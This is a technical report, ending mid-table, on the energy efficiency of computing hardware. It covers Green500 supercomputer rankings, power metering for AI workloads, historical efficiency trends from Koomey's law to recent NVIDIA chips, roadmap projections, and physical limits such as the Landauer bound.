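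However, the official ranking exaggerates the effect. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, uses the same kind of chip as KAIROS and is more than 300 times as fast. The official gap between them is 10 billion FLOP per joule, but about 7 billion of that comes from KAIROS's slower second run. At full speed, JUPITER is only 4% less efficient than KAIROS and slightly more efficient than ROMEO-2025, which is a hundredth of its size. ROMEO-2025 reached 60% of its theoretical peak in the fast run, according to TOP500's *ROMEO-2025*, while KAIROS reached 89%, so ROMEO-2025's weaker result may have nothing to do with size.

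Among the AMD machines, too, size seems to reduce efficiency by a few percent at most, which is no more than the differences that arise from cooling, tuning and software. HPC7, built for the Italian energy company Eni, is 190 times as fast as Ouranos and 5% more efficient at full speed. El Capitan, in California, is 2% less efficient than Ouranos.

LineShine's 52 billion FLOP per joule is a poor guide to the effect of size because the machine runs entirely on CPUs, without accelerators. The choice of chip can make a much larger difference. Aurora, an Intel-based American machine, is about as fast as JUPITER but draws 38.7 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), so it reaches only 26 billion FLOP per joule.

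### Two years without progress

JEDI, a small test machine for JUPITER, led the November 2024 list at 72.7 billion FLOP per joule, according to TOP500. The record rose by less than 1% over the following two years. It had risen much faster before. TOP500 gives the record as 0.357 billion in 2007 and 7.0 billion in 2015. It reached 26.2 billion in November 2020 and almost tripled in the next four years. JEDI and KAIROS both use NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU to a GPU of the H100's generation. The record has barely risen since 2024 because no newer chip has beaten the GH200 on this test.

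One explanation is that chip makers now design for low-precision AI work and spend little of the chip on FP64. DIGITIMES, citing The Register, reports that NVIDIA raised FP64 performance 3.5-fold between the A100 and the H100. The 1,200 W version of Blackwell then fell short of the 700 W H100 in FP64 matrix arithmetic. (The H100 has matrix units about twice as fast as its general FP64 rating of 34 TFLOP/s, which is how H100 machines can reach 68 billion FLOP per joule.)

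Results from the June list fit this account. TOP500 lists one machine with NVIDIA's B200, Nano4-b, at 31.5 billion FLOP per joule, less than half KAIROS's figure. Its operator, Taiwan's National Center for High Performance Computing, also runs a machine with the older H200, which reaches 36.8. Both figures come from full-speed runs, and ASUSTeK built both machines. The difference is weak evidence on its own, since the efficiency of other H200 machines on the list varies, reaching up to 58. But if the B200 were energy-efficient at FP64, it should have done clearly better than the H200.

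The American machine Lux shows how much faster newer chips are at low-precision arithmetic than at high-precision arithmetic. It entered the November 2026 list in 14th place for speed, with more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its capacity as 317 PFLOP/s in FP64 and 40,000 PFLOP/s in FP4, about 126 times as much. Lux was not among the ten most efficient machines, which had not changed since June and all scored above 66.

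The other explanation is that the newest chips go to AI data centres and never appear on the list. Only 27 new systems entered in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993. According to ITPro, TOP500 attributes this to the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard to buy, rather than to slowing technical progress. The largest newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, uses the GH200, the same chip JEDI used two years earlier.

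The shortage of parts explains why so few machines are new, but not why the new machines with newer chips fail to lead in efficiency. The emphasis on low-precision arithmetic explains that better, and it would hold back the efficiency record even if every laboratory could buy whatever it wanted. The two causes also reinforce each other, because demand from AI companies determines both what chip makers design and who gets the chips.

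The flat Green500 record is therefore not evidence that AI hardware has stopped improving. While the record stayed at 73 gigaflops per watt, NVIDIA's rated efficiency in dense FP4 more than doubled between the GB200 and Rubin. The record, which is measured in FP64, also understates how efficiently existing chips compute in the shorter number formats used for AI. Measuring a chip's efficiency on AI requires metering its power while it runs AI workloads.

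### Metering AI work

The closest AI counterpart to the Green500 is the optional power test in MLPerf, a set of standard AI benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In the power test, chip and server makers run a prescribed model and meter the whole system at its electricity supply. The model's accuracy must stay within a set distance of a reference model's, so a company can save energy with a shorter number format only if the answers remain accurate enough. The measurement boundary is similar to the Green500's, but the workload is much closer to what a data centre does. The test's main weakness is that companies choose whether to take part, so a company with a poor result need not publish it.

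For language models, the usual measure is joules per token, the average power divided by the tokens generated per second. The Jetson T5000 generates at most 78 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion weights in FP4, so each token would take about 1.7 J at that rate if the module drew its full 130 W. This figure depends on the model, the chip, the batch size, and the system boundary, and it means little unless all four are known. Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt, which comes to 864 J, is hard to compare with joules per token because prompts vary greatly in length.

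Of these, batch size has the largest effect. *Intelligence per Watt*, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, found that a data-centre accelerator gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule when it handled 64 questions at once as when it handled one. Each step down in number format towards FP4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. The choice of chip often mattered less. With one question at a time, NVIDIA's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as Apple's M4 Max, a chip for personal computers. SambaNova's SN40L, a data-centre chip, gave 6.5 to 7.4 times as many as the M4 Max.

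If the B200's advantage and the gain from batching multiply, a B200 serving 64 users would give roughly 18 to 46 times as many correct answers per joule as an M4 Max serving one. More of that gap comes from batching than from the chips.

### Correct answers per watt on personal computers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried to separate progress in chips from progress in models. They put more than a million questions to over 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer. Half the questions were real chat prompts and most of the rest were reasoning problems. They scored benchmark questions by exact match with the known answer, and had a second language model judge whether each answer to a chat prompt was at least as good as one from a much larger model.

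The researchers measured power with software that read the sensors built into each accelerator every 50 milliseconds, not with a meter at the plug. They note that such readings can be wrong by 10% to 15%. The measurements exclude the rest of the computer, and each machine handled one question at a time.

For each year, the researchers paired the best local model with a leading local chip. The last column below is calculated from their results by dividing the share of correct answers by accuracy per watt.

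| Year | Model | Chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt | Implied average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

The table shows what produced the 5.3-fold rise in accuracy per watt. The 3.1-fold gain credited to models is the increase in the share of correct answers, and the 1.7-fold gain credited to hardware is the decrease in average power. The hardware gain would still be 1.7-fold if the newer chip drew 171 W but took ten times as long to produce each answer.

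Accuracy per joule does not have this flaw. It improved by a factor of 18, of which hardware contributed a factor of 5.9. Counted in doublings, hardware supplied 2.6 of the 4.2 in accuracy per joule, or about three-fifths, but 0.8 of the 2.4 in accuracy per watt, or a third. Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend accuracy per watt for devices limited by heat and accuracy per joule for those with a limited supply of energy. A battery-powered robot can be limited by either, but how long it runs on a charge depends on joules.

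There are several reasons to treat the hardware factors with caution:

- The chip assigned to 2023 was several years old by then. NVIDIA's datasheet for the Quadro RTX 6000 dates from March 2019 and Apple's specifications for the M4 Max from 2024, so the 5.9-fold gain took about five years of chip development, or roughly 40% a year.
- The system boundaries differ. On the Apple computer, the researchers counted only the GPU part of the chip, whereas NVIDIA's sensors report the power of the whole card, including its memory. This favours the newer chip.
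- The implied 171 W for the M4 Max is higher than the 145 W that the researchers give as the lowest power of any accelerator in the comparison, which is presumably that same chip. The published figures may not be fully consistent.
- Some of the hardware gain may belong to the models. Accuracy tripled while accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, so energy per question fell by a factor of about 5.9, which is the entire hardware contribution. But the newer model also uses fewer weights per token, about 5 billion against Mixtral's 12.9 billion, and would need less energy per token on any chip. Against that, it writes out more reasoning before it answers.

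The model factor is also limited, because accuracy on this set of questions can rise by only another factor of 1.4 before it reaches 100%. After that, accuracy per watt or per joule can rise only if power or energy use falls, through better chips or through smaller models with the same accuracy. Models could still improve on harder questions, but measuring that would require a new test.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated how much energy smaller models could save on a day's traffic of 80.2 million questions. In the baseline, a model with 235 billion weights answered every question on NVIDIA H200 accelerators in batches of 16. In the alternative, a program sent each question to one of four small models on an M4 Max if it predicted that a small model could answer, and otherwise to the large model. This cut energy use by 80% when the program always chose correctly, and by 64% when it chose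 correctly 80% of the time and questions sent to the wrong small model were redirected to the large one.

The researchers attribute most of this saving to the size of the models, since the M4 Max is the less efficient chip. The simulation does not include small models running on data-centre accelerators in large batches, which the batching results suggest would use even less energy. The finding is useful for robots because it shows that a small model can handle most ordinary requests. The best single local model answered 71% of the questions correctly, and at least one local model was correct on 89% of them. The 89% figure assumes that the right model is chosen for every question. Accuracy was lower on technical subjects such as engineering.

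## Past rates of improvement and published projections

Performance per watt in one set of NVIDIA chips rises by an estimated 14% or 65% a year, depending on the number format. Over ten years, these rates compound to gains of about 4-fold and 150-fold. Other studies report rates in between. Much of the spread comes from choices about what to count, so a projection for robots or data centres has to start from a rate that fits their workloads.

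### Koomey's law and the slowdown after 2000

The best-known trend is named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) covered computers from ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube machine announced in 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009. For each one, they divided the computations it could complete in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. The speeds came mostly from a dataset by the economist William Nordhaus, and the power figures were measurements. On average, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a gain of 55% a year.

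The pace varied within that period. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years among vacuum-tube machines, rose faster during the change to transistors around 1960, and then improved more slowly for a while. The efficiency of PCs doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009. Machines of the same year could differ in efficiency by a factor of two or three, but these differences were small compared with the growth over six decades.

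From the 1970s, most of the improvement came from shrinking transistors. Switching a transistor takes energy proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance charged and V is the supply voltage. Until about 2000, manufacturers reduced both together, which is called Dennard scaling. If every length shrinks to 0.7 of its former value and the voltage falls in proportion, the energy per switch falls to 0.7³, or about a third. With a new generation every two years, efficiency would double every 1.3 years. If the voltage stays constant, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its former value, and efficiency would double only every 3.9 years.

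Manufacturers could not keep lowering the voltage, because transistors leak current when the voltage is too low. Koomey re-analysed his 2011 data for the years after 2000 and reports in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that peak efficiency doubled only every 2.6 years, a gain of 31% a year. Data that the chip maker AMD supplied for 2008 to 2016 followed almost exactly the same trend. AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* gives a similar doubling time of 2.5 years, but it relies on Koomey's publications, so it adds no independent evidence.

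According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the energy efficiency of the top supercomputer on the Green500 list rose from 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. This 14.5-fold gain in about ten years means efficiency doubled roughly every 2.6 years. The record has barely moved since 2024.

Koomey and his co-author Sam Naffziger of AMD argued that peak efficiency is the wrong measure for many devices, which spend most of their time idle or asleep. Even business servers ran near full load only 5% to 15% of the time, according to the 2011 paper. Efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016, because designers cut the power that idle machines draw. This matters for a robot whose computer often waits for the next command, but much less for a data-centre accelerator, which is so expensive that its owner tries to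 keep it busy.

### Trends in AI chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2024 that leading GPUs and TPUs become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which doubles their efficiency about every two years. The estimate uses rated speed in FP16 on the chips' matrix units, the circuits that perform many multiplications and additions at once. Epoch AI's page *AI energy use*, which has entries up to September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40%.

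Del Sozzo and colleagues collected ratings for 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They also picked out 18 top performers, roughly one for each year, and fitted an exponential curve to each measure:

efficiency in year t = α × e^(βt)

The yearly gain is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For the top performers in FP16, efficiency rose 55.4% a year, so β is about 0.44 and the doubling time is 1.57 years. This equals Koomey's original figure, though the two studies used almost entirely different methods.

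The top chip's power use also rose, from 170.9 W in 2007 to 1,100 W in 2025, an average of 8.6% a year. Combined with the 55.4% yearly gain in efficiency, this gives the reported 68.7% yearly growth in speed (1.554 × 1.086). Most of the extra speed therefore came from better efficiency, and the rest from higher power.

Prices of the top chips grew 22.7% a year, faster than power, so speed per dollar improved more slowly than speed per watt. FP16 speed per dollar rose about 41% a year among the 68 GPUs with known release prices, compared with about 55% a year for speed per watt across all 102. If both trends held, buying the chips would make up a growing share of the cost of computing, and electricity a shrinking one. Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest this but say it still needs confirming.

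| Machines counted | Basis | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds, 1946–2009 | Full load, measured power | 55% | 1.57 years |
| Computers of all kinds, after 2000 | Full load, measured power | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Best Green500 machine, 2013–2023 | FP64 Linpack, measured power | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs | Rated, FP16 | 40% | 2 years |
| Top NVIDIA GPUs, 2007–2025 | Rated, FP16 | 55% | 1.57 years |
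| All 102 NVIDIA GPUs | Rated, sparse FP16 | 65% | 1.4 years |
| NVIDIA GPUs with few FP64 units | Rated, FP64 | 14% | 5.2 years |
| Top NVIDIA GPUs | Rated, memory bandwidth | 19% | 3.9 years |

### Why the rates differ

Epoch AI's figure is lower than Del Sozzo and colleagues' partly because Epoch AI's hardware data cover about 170 devices from several makers, including rarely used ones, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include only the chips that most AI developers buy.

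Estimates of improvement also depend on how they treat matrix units. NVIDIA introduced these units in 2017, and together with FP16 hardware, which arrived a year earlier, they raised FP16 speed by roughly a factor of ten. Epoch AI analyses matrix units and general-purpose units separately, while Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them because both compete for space on the chip. Their growth rates therefore include the full 2017 jump. The difference is clearest in speed. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Rahman puts the yearly growth in FP16 speed at 36%, against 62% in Del Sozzo and colleagues' full set.

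Both methods are reasonable. The combined series shows what a buyer could get each year, while the separate series comes closer to showing how fast one kind of circuit improves. The separate series is the better guide to the future because a chip maker can introduce matrix units only once. Even the FP16 series mixes formats, however, because NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, and Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for the older ones.

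Rated figures also differ from measured ones. A datasheet's peak speed assumes a clock rate that the chip can hold only for a limited time, and thermal design power is often about two-thirds of a chip's maximum power draw. These errors don't affect the growth rate if they stay proportionally the same across generations, but if chip makers' ratings have come to overstate efficiency by more over time, trends based on them overstate the rate of improvement.

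Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, combines efficiency gains with gains from lower precision, sparsity and higher power. In 2024, Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 (FP16) to 20,000 on Blackwell (sparse FP4). Moving from FP16 to FP4 accounts for a factor of 4, sparsity for a factor of 2, and the increase in rated power from 300 W to 1,200 W for another factor of 4. The remaining factor of about 33 is the gain in dense FP16 efficiency, which is 55% a year, compared with the law's headline rate of 138%.

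The choice of years can change a result just as much. Chip makers improve their products in steps, so a trend looks steeper if it ends just after a new generation arrives than if it ends just before. Epoch AI calculated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and found average growth of 49% a year. But performance per dollar rose only 23% from 2023 to 2024, then 91% from 2024 to 2025, when Blackwell chips dominated purchases.

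### Splitting a recent gain by cause

The best dense rating of the H100 is 2.83 TFLOP per joule, in FP8. The B300, the version of the GB300 for eight-GPU servers, reaches 14,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 at 1,100 W, or 12.7 TFLOP per joule. This 4.5-fold gain in three years has several parts:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Half as many bits per number (FP8 to FP4) | 2 |
| Additional FP4 speed beyond the usual doubling | 1.56 |
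| Better efficiency in the same format (FP8) | 1.45 |
| Total | 4.5 |

The B300 is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, instead of the usual 2 times, because NVIDIA gave the chip extra FP4 hardware. Models that can use FP4 get nearly all of the format-related gain, a factor of 3.1 out of 4.5.

Manufacturing contributed little to this step, because the chipmaker TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process and Blackwell on 4NP, a refined version from the same generation. Most of the 1.45-fold gain in FP8 efficiency must therefore come from design. For example, a Blackwell GPU joins two large chips, and spreading the work over more silicon allows a lower clock speed and voltage.

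The next step, from the GB200 to Rubin, included a new manufacturing generation, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The dense FP4 rating per joule rose 2.3-fold. TSMC advertised its first 3-nanometre process as using 25% to 30% less power than its 5-nanometre process at the same speed, which would raise efficiency by a factor of 1.33 to 1.43. The GB200 uses 4NP, an improved 5-nanometre process, so the manufacturing gain was probably below 1.43 and design probably contributed a factor of at least 1.6. If Rubin draws 2,300 W, as Tom's Hardware reported, the rating per joule rose only 1.8-fold and the design factor falls to about 1.3.

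From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency in each chip's best format rose 6.9-fold. FP4 contributed a factor of about 2, manufacturing at most 1.4, and design at least 2.4. The design factor is what remains after dividing out the other two, so it also includes any change in how NVIDIA rates its chips. The pattern is similar for robot computers. The Jetson T5000's rated efficiency is 3.5 times the Orin's, but the change from INT8 to FP4 probably accounts for a factor of 2, which leaves about 1.7 for manufacturing and design together.

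### Which gains can repeat

Number formats can't get much shorter. Since 2016, NVIDIA has halved their length three times, from FP32 to FP4, which would have raised rated efficiency by a factor of 8 even without better circuits. At most two halvings remain, to 2-bit numbers, which can take only 4 values, and then to 1-bit numbers, which can take only 2. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that accuracy falls as formats get shorter and that converting a model to a shorter format adds work. Sparsity is also a one-time gain, at most doubling rated efficiency.

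Chip makers can also free up space by removing circuits that AI does not need, as NVIDIA has done with FP64. This cannot continue for long, because the B300 has very little FP64 hardware left. Removing FP64 circuits may also have improved efficiency less than it seems. AMD's top GPU of 2025 keeps a full set of them and has 63 times the B300's FP64 speed, but its FP16 efficiency is only about 12% lower, with 1.12 times the speed at 1.27 times the power. The comparison is rough because the two chips differ in many other ways.

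Manufacturing keeps improving efficiency, though each generation now brings a smaller gain than it did under Dennard scaling. Memory bandwidth per watt has also grown steadily, by 19% a year for NVIDIA's top chips, helped by the switch to stacked memory in 2016. Design improvements are the hardest to predict. There may never be another as large as the introduction of matrix units, but engineers keep finding smaller ones, such as moving data over shorter distances.

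Epoch AI estimates that GPUs have improved by about 20% a year in raw operations per second, not counting the additional gains from matrix units and short number formats. Because power also rose, efficiency grew more slowly than speed.

### How earlier projections fared

In 2011, Koomey and colleagues expected the electricity needed for a fixed task to keep halving every 1.5 years. An earlier version of their study, *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, projected that the trends would continue for at least the next five to ten years. If efficiency had doubled every 1.5 years, it would have risen 100-fold in a decade. The best Green500 result rose only 14.5-fold in the decade from 2013, so the projection was too high by a factor of about seven.

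The slowdown had begun about ten years before the paper appeared. Koomey and colleagues missed it because they fitted one line to 63 years of data, and a few years of slower growth at the end hardly change its slope.

Forecasts have also been too pessimistic. *Green HPC* (2024) cites a 2011 study of supercomputer performance and energy use up to 2024, which projected that only machines combining different kinds of processor would reach one exaFLOP/s (1,000 PFLOP/s), and that they would need up to 100 MW. JUPITER reaches that speed on 15.8 MW. LineShine, which uses only CPUs, reaches more than twice that speed on 42.2 MW.

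Epoch AI's 40% a year is recent, but four years of chips since the H100 already allow a check. At 40% a year, efficiency should have risen 3.8-fold between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026. NVIDIA's ratings give three different answers:

| Format | H100 (TFLOP per joule) | Rubin (TFLOP per joule) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 1.41 | 2.22 | 12% |
| FP8 on both | 2.83 | 9.72 | 36% |
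| Best format on each | 2.83 (FP8) | 19.4 (FP4) | 62% |

In FP16, the format Epoch AI used, progress has fallen far behind the trend. Extending the trend from Meta's MTIA, the most efficient chip in 2024, gives about 4 TFLOP per joule by late 2026, but Rubin achieves 2.2 and the most efficient Blackwell chip, the B100, achieves 2.5. Other makers' newest chips might do better. Rubin has almost kept up with the 40% trend in FP8 and has exceeded it in the best available format. If Rubin draws 2,300 W, its rates of improvement in the three formats would fall to 5%, 28% and 52%.

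The objection to Koomey's fit also applies to the long fit by Del Sozzo and colleagues. It assumes a constant rate over 18 years, so the average of 55% in FP16 includes the jump of 2016 and 2017 and hides the recent slowdown. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will last, because many of the gains came from short-term measures such as lower precision and joining several chips into one GPU.

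### Roadmaps and company goals

The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, published by the engineering association IEEE, covers the years to 2037. Its working groups from industry and research expect a new manufacturing generation every two to three years, and their targets include cutting the energy per transistor switch by at least 20% each generation at a given speed. A 20% cut every two and a half years would raise efficiency about 9% a year, or 1.6-fold in five years and 2.4-fold in ten. Improvements in chip design and number formats would add to this, since the target covers only transistors.

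TSMC claims somewhat larger gains. It says that its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025, uses 25% to 30% less power than its improved 3-nanometre process at the same speed. It expects a similar saving from the next full generation, A14, which it plans for 2028. Together, the two steps would multiply efficiency by 1.8 to 2. Large AI chips tend to adopt a new process some years after phone chips do, so they might not have the full gain until 2030 or later.

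A foundry's figure for power savings describes standard test circuits at a fixed speed. Chip designers can instead use the improvement to run faster at equal power, and they usually choose a mix of lower power and higher speed. The saving applies to logic circuits, while wires and memory improve less.

AMD sets public efficiency goals for entire systems. In 2021 it promised to make servers for AI training and scientific computing 30 times as efficient by 2025 as they had been in 2020, and it later reported a 38-fold gain. That is 107% a year, far above every efficiency trend described here. Its current goal is a 20-fold gain for AI racks between 2024 and 2030, or 65% a year. This goal covers the whole rack, so faster links between chips count towards it as well as better chips. AMD chooses the measure and reports the result itself, so meeting a goal does not show that FLOP per joule rose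 by the same factor.

NVIDIA announces products earlier than their power ratings. In March 2025, it presented plans for Rubin Ultra in 2027, followed by Feynman in 2028. A Rubin Ultra rack would deliver 15 exaFLOP/s in FP4 on 600 kW, or 25 TFLOP per joule. A current Rubin rack delivers 3.6 exaFLOP/s in sparse FP4, or about 16 TFLOP per joule at the 227 kW for which Supermicro provides cooling. If both figures use the sparse rating, Rubin Ultra would be 1.6 times as efficient as Rubin. Such details often change before a product ships, as Rubin's power limit did.

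Few forecasters try to predict performance per watt independently. Epoch AI has forecast the power needed for the largest training runs up to 2030 by extending existing trends in efficiency, training compute and the length of runs, so its forecast cannot confirm the efficiency trend. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article on brain-inspired hardware, describes the trend as flattening near a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation for ordinary CMOS chips, although Rubin's rating already comes to about 52 femtojoules in FP4.

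### Five and ten years ahead

Compounding the main rates gives very different results, especially over ten years:

| Assumed rate | Yearly gain | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE target for transistors alone | 9% | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Memory bandwidth per watt, top NVIDIA chips | 19% | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Koomey's trend after 2000 | 31% | 3.8-fold | 14-fold |
| Epoch AI's trend | 40% | 5.4-fold | 29-fold |
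| Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 trend | 55% | 9-fold | 82-fold |

Koomey's later trend is slightly sensitive to rounding: a doubling time of 2.7 years would give 3.6-fold and 13-fold.

The roadmaps make a gain of about 4-fold over five years plausible. TSMC's next two process steps would provide 1.8-fold to 2-fold, so chip design would have to contribute roughly a factor of 2. Designers achieved more than that in the four years between the H100 and Rubin, though partly with one-time measures. A 5.4-fold gain would require a factor of 2.6 to 3 from design, slightly more than they achieved in that period. Such a gain is possible if NVIDIA and AMD deliver what they have announced, and it is more likely for the shortest number formats than for FP16.

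These rates would be harder to sustain for ten years. If foundries keep offering power savings of 25% to 30% every three years, manufacturing would improve efficiency about 3-fold over the decade. The IEEE target implies only 2.4-fold. Reaching 14-fold would then require a 4-fold to 6-fold gain from design, without much help from shorter number formats, and reaching 29-fold would require a 9-fold to 12-fold gain. None of the published plans identifies a source for improvements that large. The lower of the two rates is therefore nearer the top of a reasonable ten-year range than the middle.

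A 3.8-fold to 5.4-fold gain over five years would bring a data-centre chip like Rubin to 74 to 105 TFLOP per joule in dense FP4. It would bring a robot module like the T5000 to 30 to 43 TFLOP per joule, so a 100 W computer could perform 3 to 4.3 PFLOP/s.

Whether a robot could use that speed depends on its memory. The T5000 reads 2.1 GB from memory per joule. If that figure grew at the 19% a year of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, which use a faster kind of memory, it would reach about 5 GB per joule in five years. The limit for the language model with 7 billion weights in FP4 would then rise from 78 to about 190 tokens a second at the same 130 W. This 2.4-fold gain would be the same whether arithmetic improved 3.8-fold or 5.4-fold.

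## How far physics lets efficiency rise

Roadmaps describe what chip makers plan to build, and the longest ends in 2037. Physics sets two further limits. The first is the minimum heat that erasing information releases, which is known exactly but is so far below what today's chips release that it hardly affects their design. The second is the best efficiency that ordinary transistors and wires could reach, which is much closer to today's chips but much less certain.

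### The Landauer limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. A bit starts in one of two states, 0 or 1, and erasure leaves it in a single fixed state. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit therefore changes its entropy by

k ln 1 − k ln 2 = −k ln 2

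Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q released at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is 2.9 × 10^-21 J per bit erased at room temperature (300 K) and 3.6 × 10^-21 J at 100°C. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu give 4 × 10^-21 J at 300 K, which is kT without the factor ln 2. The error doesn't affect their result, because they use the number only as a starting point for a much wider range.

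Ordinary logic constantly erases bits. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. If one FP4 operation erased 300 bits, the Landauer limit would allow about 10^18 operations per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin is rated at 19.4 trillion operations per joule, or 52 femtojoules per operation, which is the minimum heat for erasing 18 million bits.

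### The energy of a reliable switch

Ho and colleagues' estimate covers conventional CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present processors. For each FP4 operation, they add the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them.

A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion can push the bit over it. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. With a barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, the chance would be one half, so the transistor would store nothing. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock rate of 1.83 GHz, which gives about 1.5 × 10^20 chances of an error per second. Keeping the whole chip to one error a second would take a barrier of about 46 kT, or 1.9 × 10^-19 J, which is 66 times the Landauer limit.

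Ho and colleagues likewise allow one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. Based on earlier studies, they use 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J per switch. They assume the transistor loses all of this energy as heat, because present chips discharge their transistors abruptly.

### How many switches an operation needs

Multiplying two 4-bit numbers by the school method takes 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products, one AND gate for each. Eight full adders and four half adders then sum them. With 6 transistors per AND gate, 28 per full adder and 12 per half adder, the circuit has

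(16 × 6) + (8 × 28) + (4 × 12) = 368 transistors

Ho and colleagues round this down to 300 transistors, because designers can merge some of the parts. They set the minimum at 30 switches per operation, because only about 10% of the transistors in a typical chip switch in any clock cycle.

Real chips need far more circuitry. The H100's FP16 rating works out to 541,000 operations per clock cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of the transistors serve FP16 arithmetic, or about 49,000 per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier should need about 4,800, so control logic and other overheads multiply the count by ten. They therefore set the upper limit for an FP4 operation at 3,000 switches, which is ten times the bare circuit's 300 transistors and assumes that none are idle.

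Multiplying the two ranges gives 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule for the transistors alone.

### Charging the wires

Each switching transistor also has to charge the wire that carries its signal onward. The energy for all the wires in one operation is

E = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

**Capacitance.** On-chip wires now have a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre, which is hard to lower. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulating materials could lower the capacitance by a factor of four at most, and many are too brittle for chip manufacture. Spacing the wires further apart makes the chip larger, so signals have further to travel, and at the H100's clock rate even light covers only 16 cm per cycle. Ho and colleagues nonetheless assume a tenfold reduction in their optimistic case.

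One estimate is that each switching transistor in an H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the 48-nanometre spacing of transistors in a modern process. The same estimate applies that factor of five to smaller transistors. The IEEE roadmap expects a spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037, which gives 190 nanometres of wire. The smallest transistor considered possible in the estimate is 2.5 nanometres wide, which gives 12.5 nanometres of wire.

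**Number of wires.** They assume one wire per switch, so the range is again 30 to 3,000.

Chips now run at about 0.7 V. The theoretical minimum for a working switch is 0.036 V, but at that voltage even an ideal transistor passes only four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues consider this voltage impractical for complex logic. They use 0.1 V as the lower limit and the IEEE roadmap's 0.6 V as the upper.

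The formula uses CV², twice the ½CV² stored on a charged wire, because it counts a full cycle, in which the circuit loses ½CV² charging the wire and another ½CV² discharging it. If each operation involved only half a cycle per wire, the wire energy would be half as large, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

### Why leakage drops out

Transistors also leak current when they are off. For an older planar design, Ho and colleagues assume a leakage of 10 nanoamperes per transistor, which at 0.65 V would amount to 520 W for a chip with as many transistors as the H100. Manufacturers solved this in the 2010s with FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon. These leak about 2 × 10^-13 amperes each, or 0.01 W for the whole chip, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out.

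This step is weaker at the low end of Ho and colleagues' voltage range. The current through an ideal transistor changes at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts, so at 0.1 V the on-current is at most 46 times the leakage. In this model, a transistor that leaks 2 × 10^-13 amperes would need about 30 nanoseconds to charge a typical wire, while the H100's clock cycle lasts about half a nanosecond. A faster transistor would have to leak much more at that voltage. Studies they cite found the lowest total energy at about 0.2 V for this reason, and one source puts the practical minimum at 0.5 V. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays high enough.

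### The result, and one estimate by hand

Ho and colleagues draw a random value for each quantity from its range, add the two energies and repeat. The draws are log-uniform, so a value between 30 and 300 is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Since they do not know how the quantities depend on one another, they also add random positive and negative correlations, which widens the spread.

The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 10^15 to 2.4 × 10^16.

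The middle of each range gives a simple check:

| Quantity | Range | Middle (geometric) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
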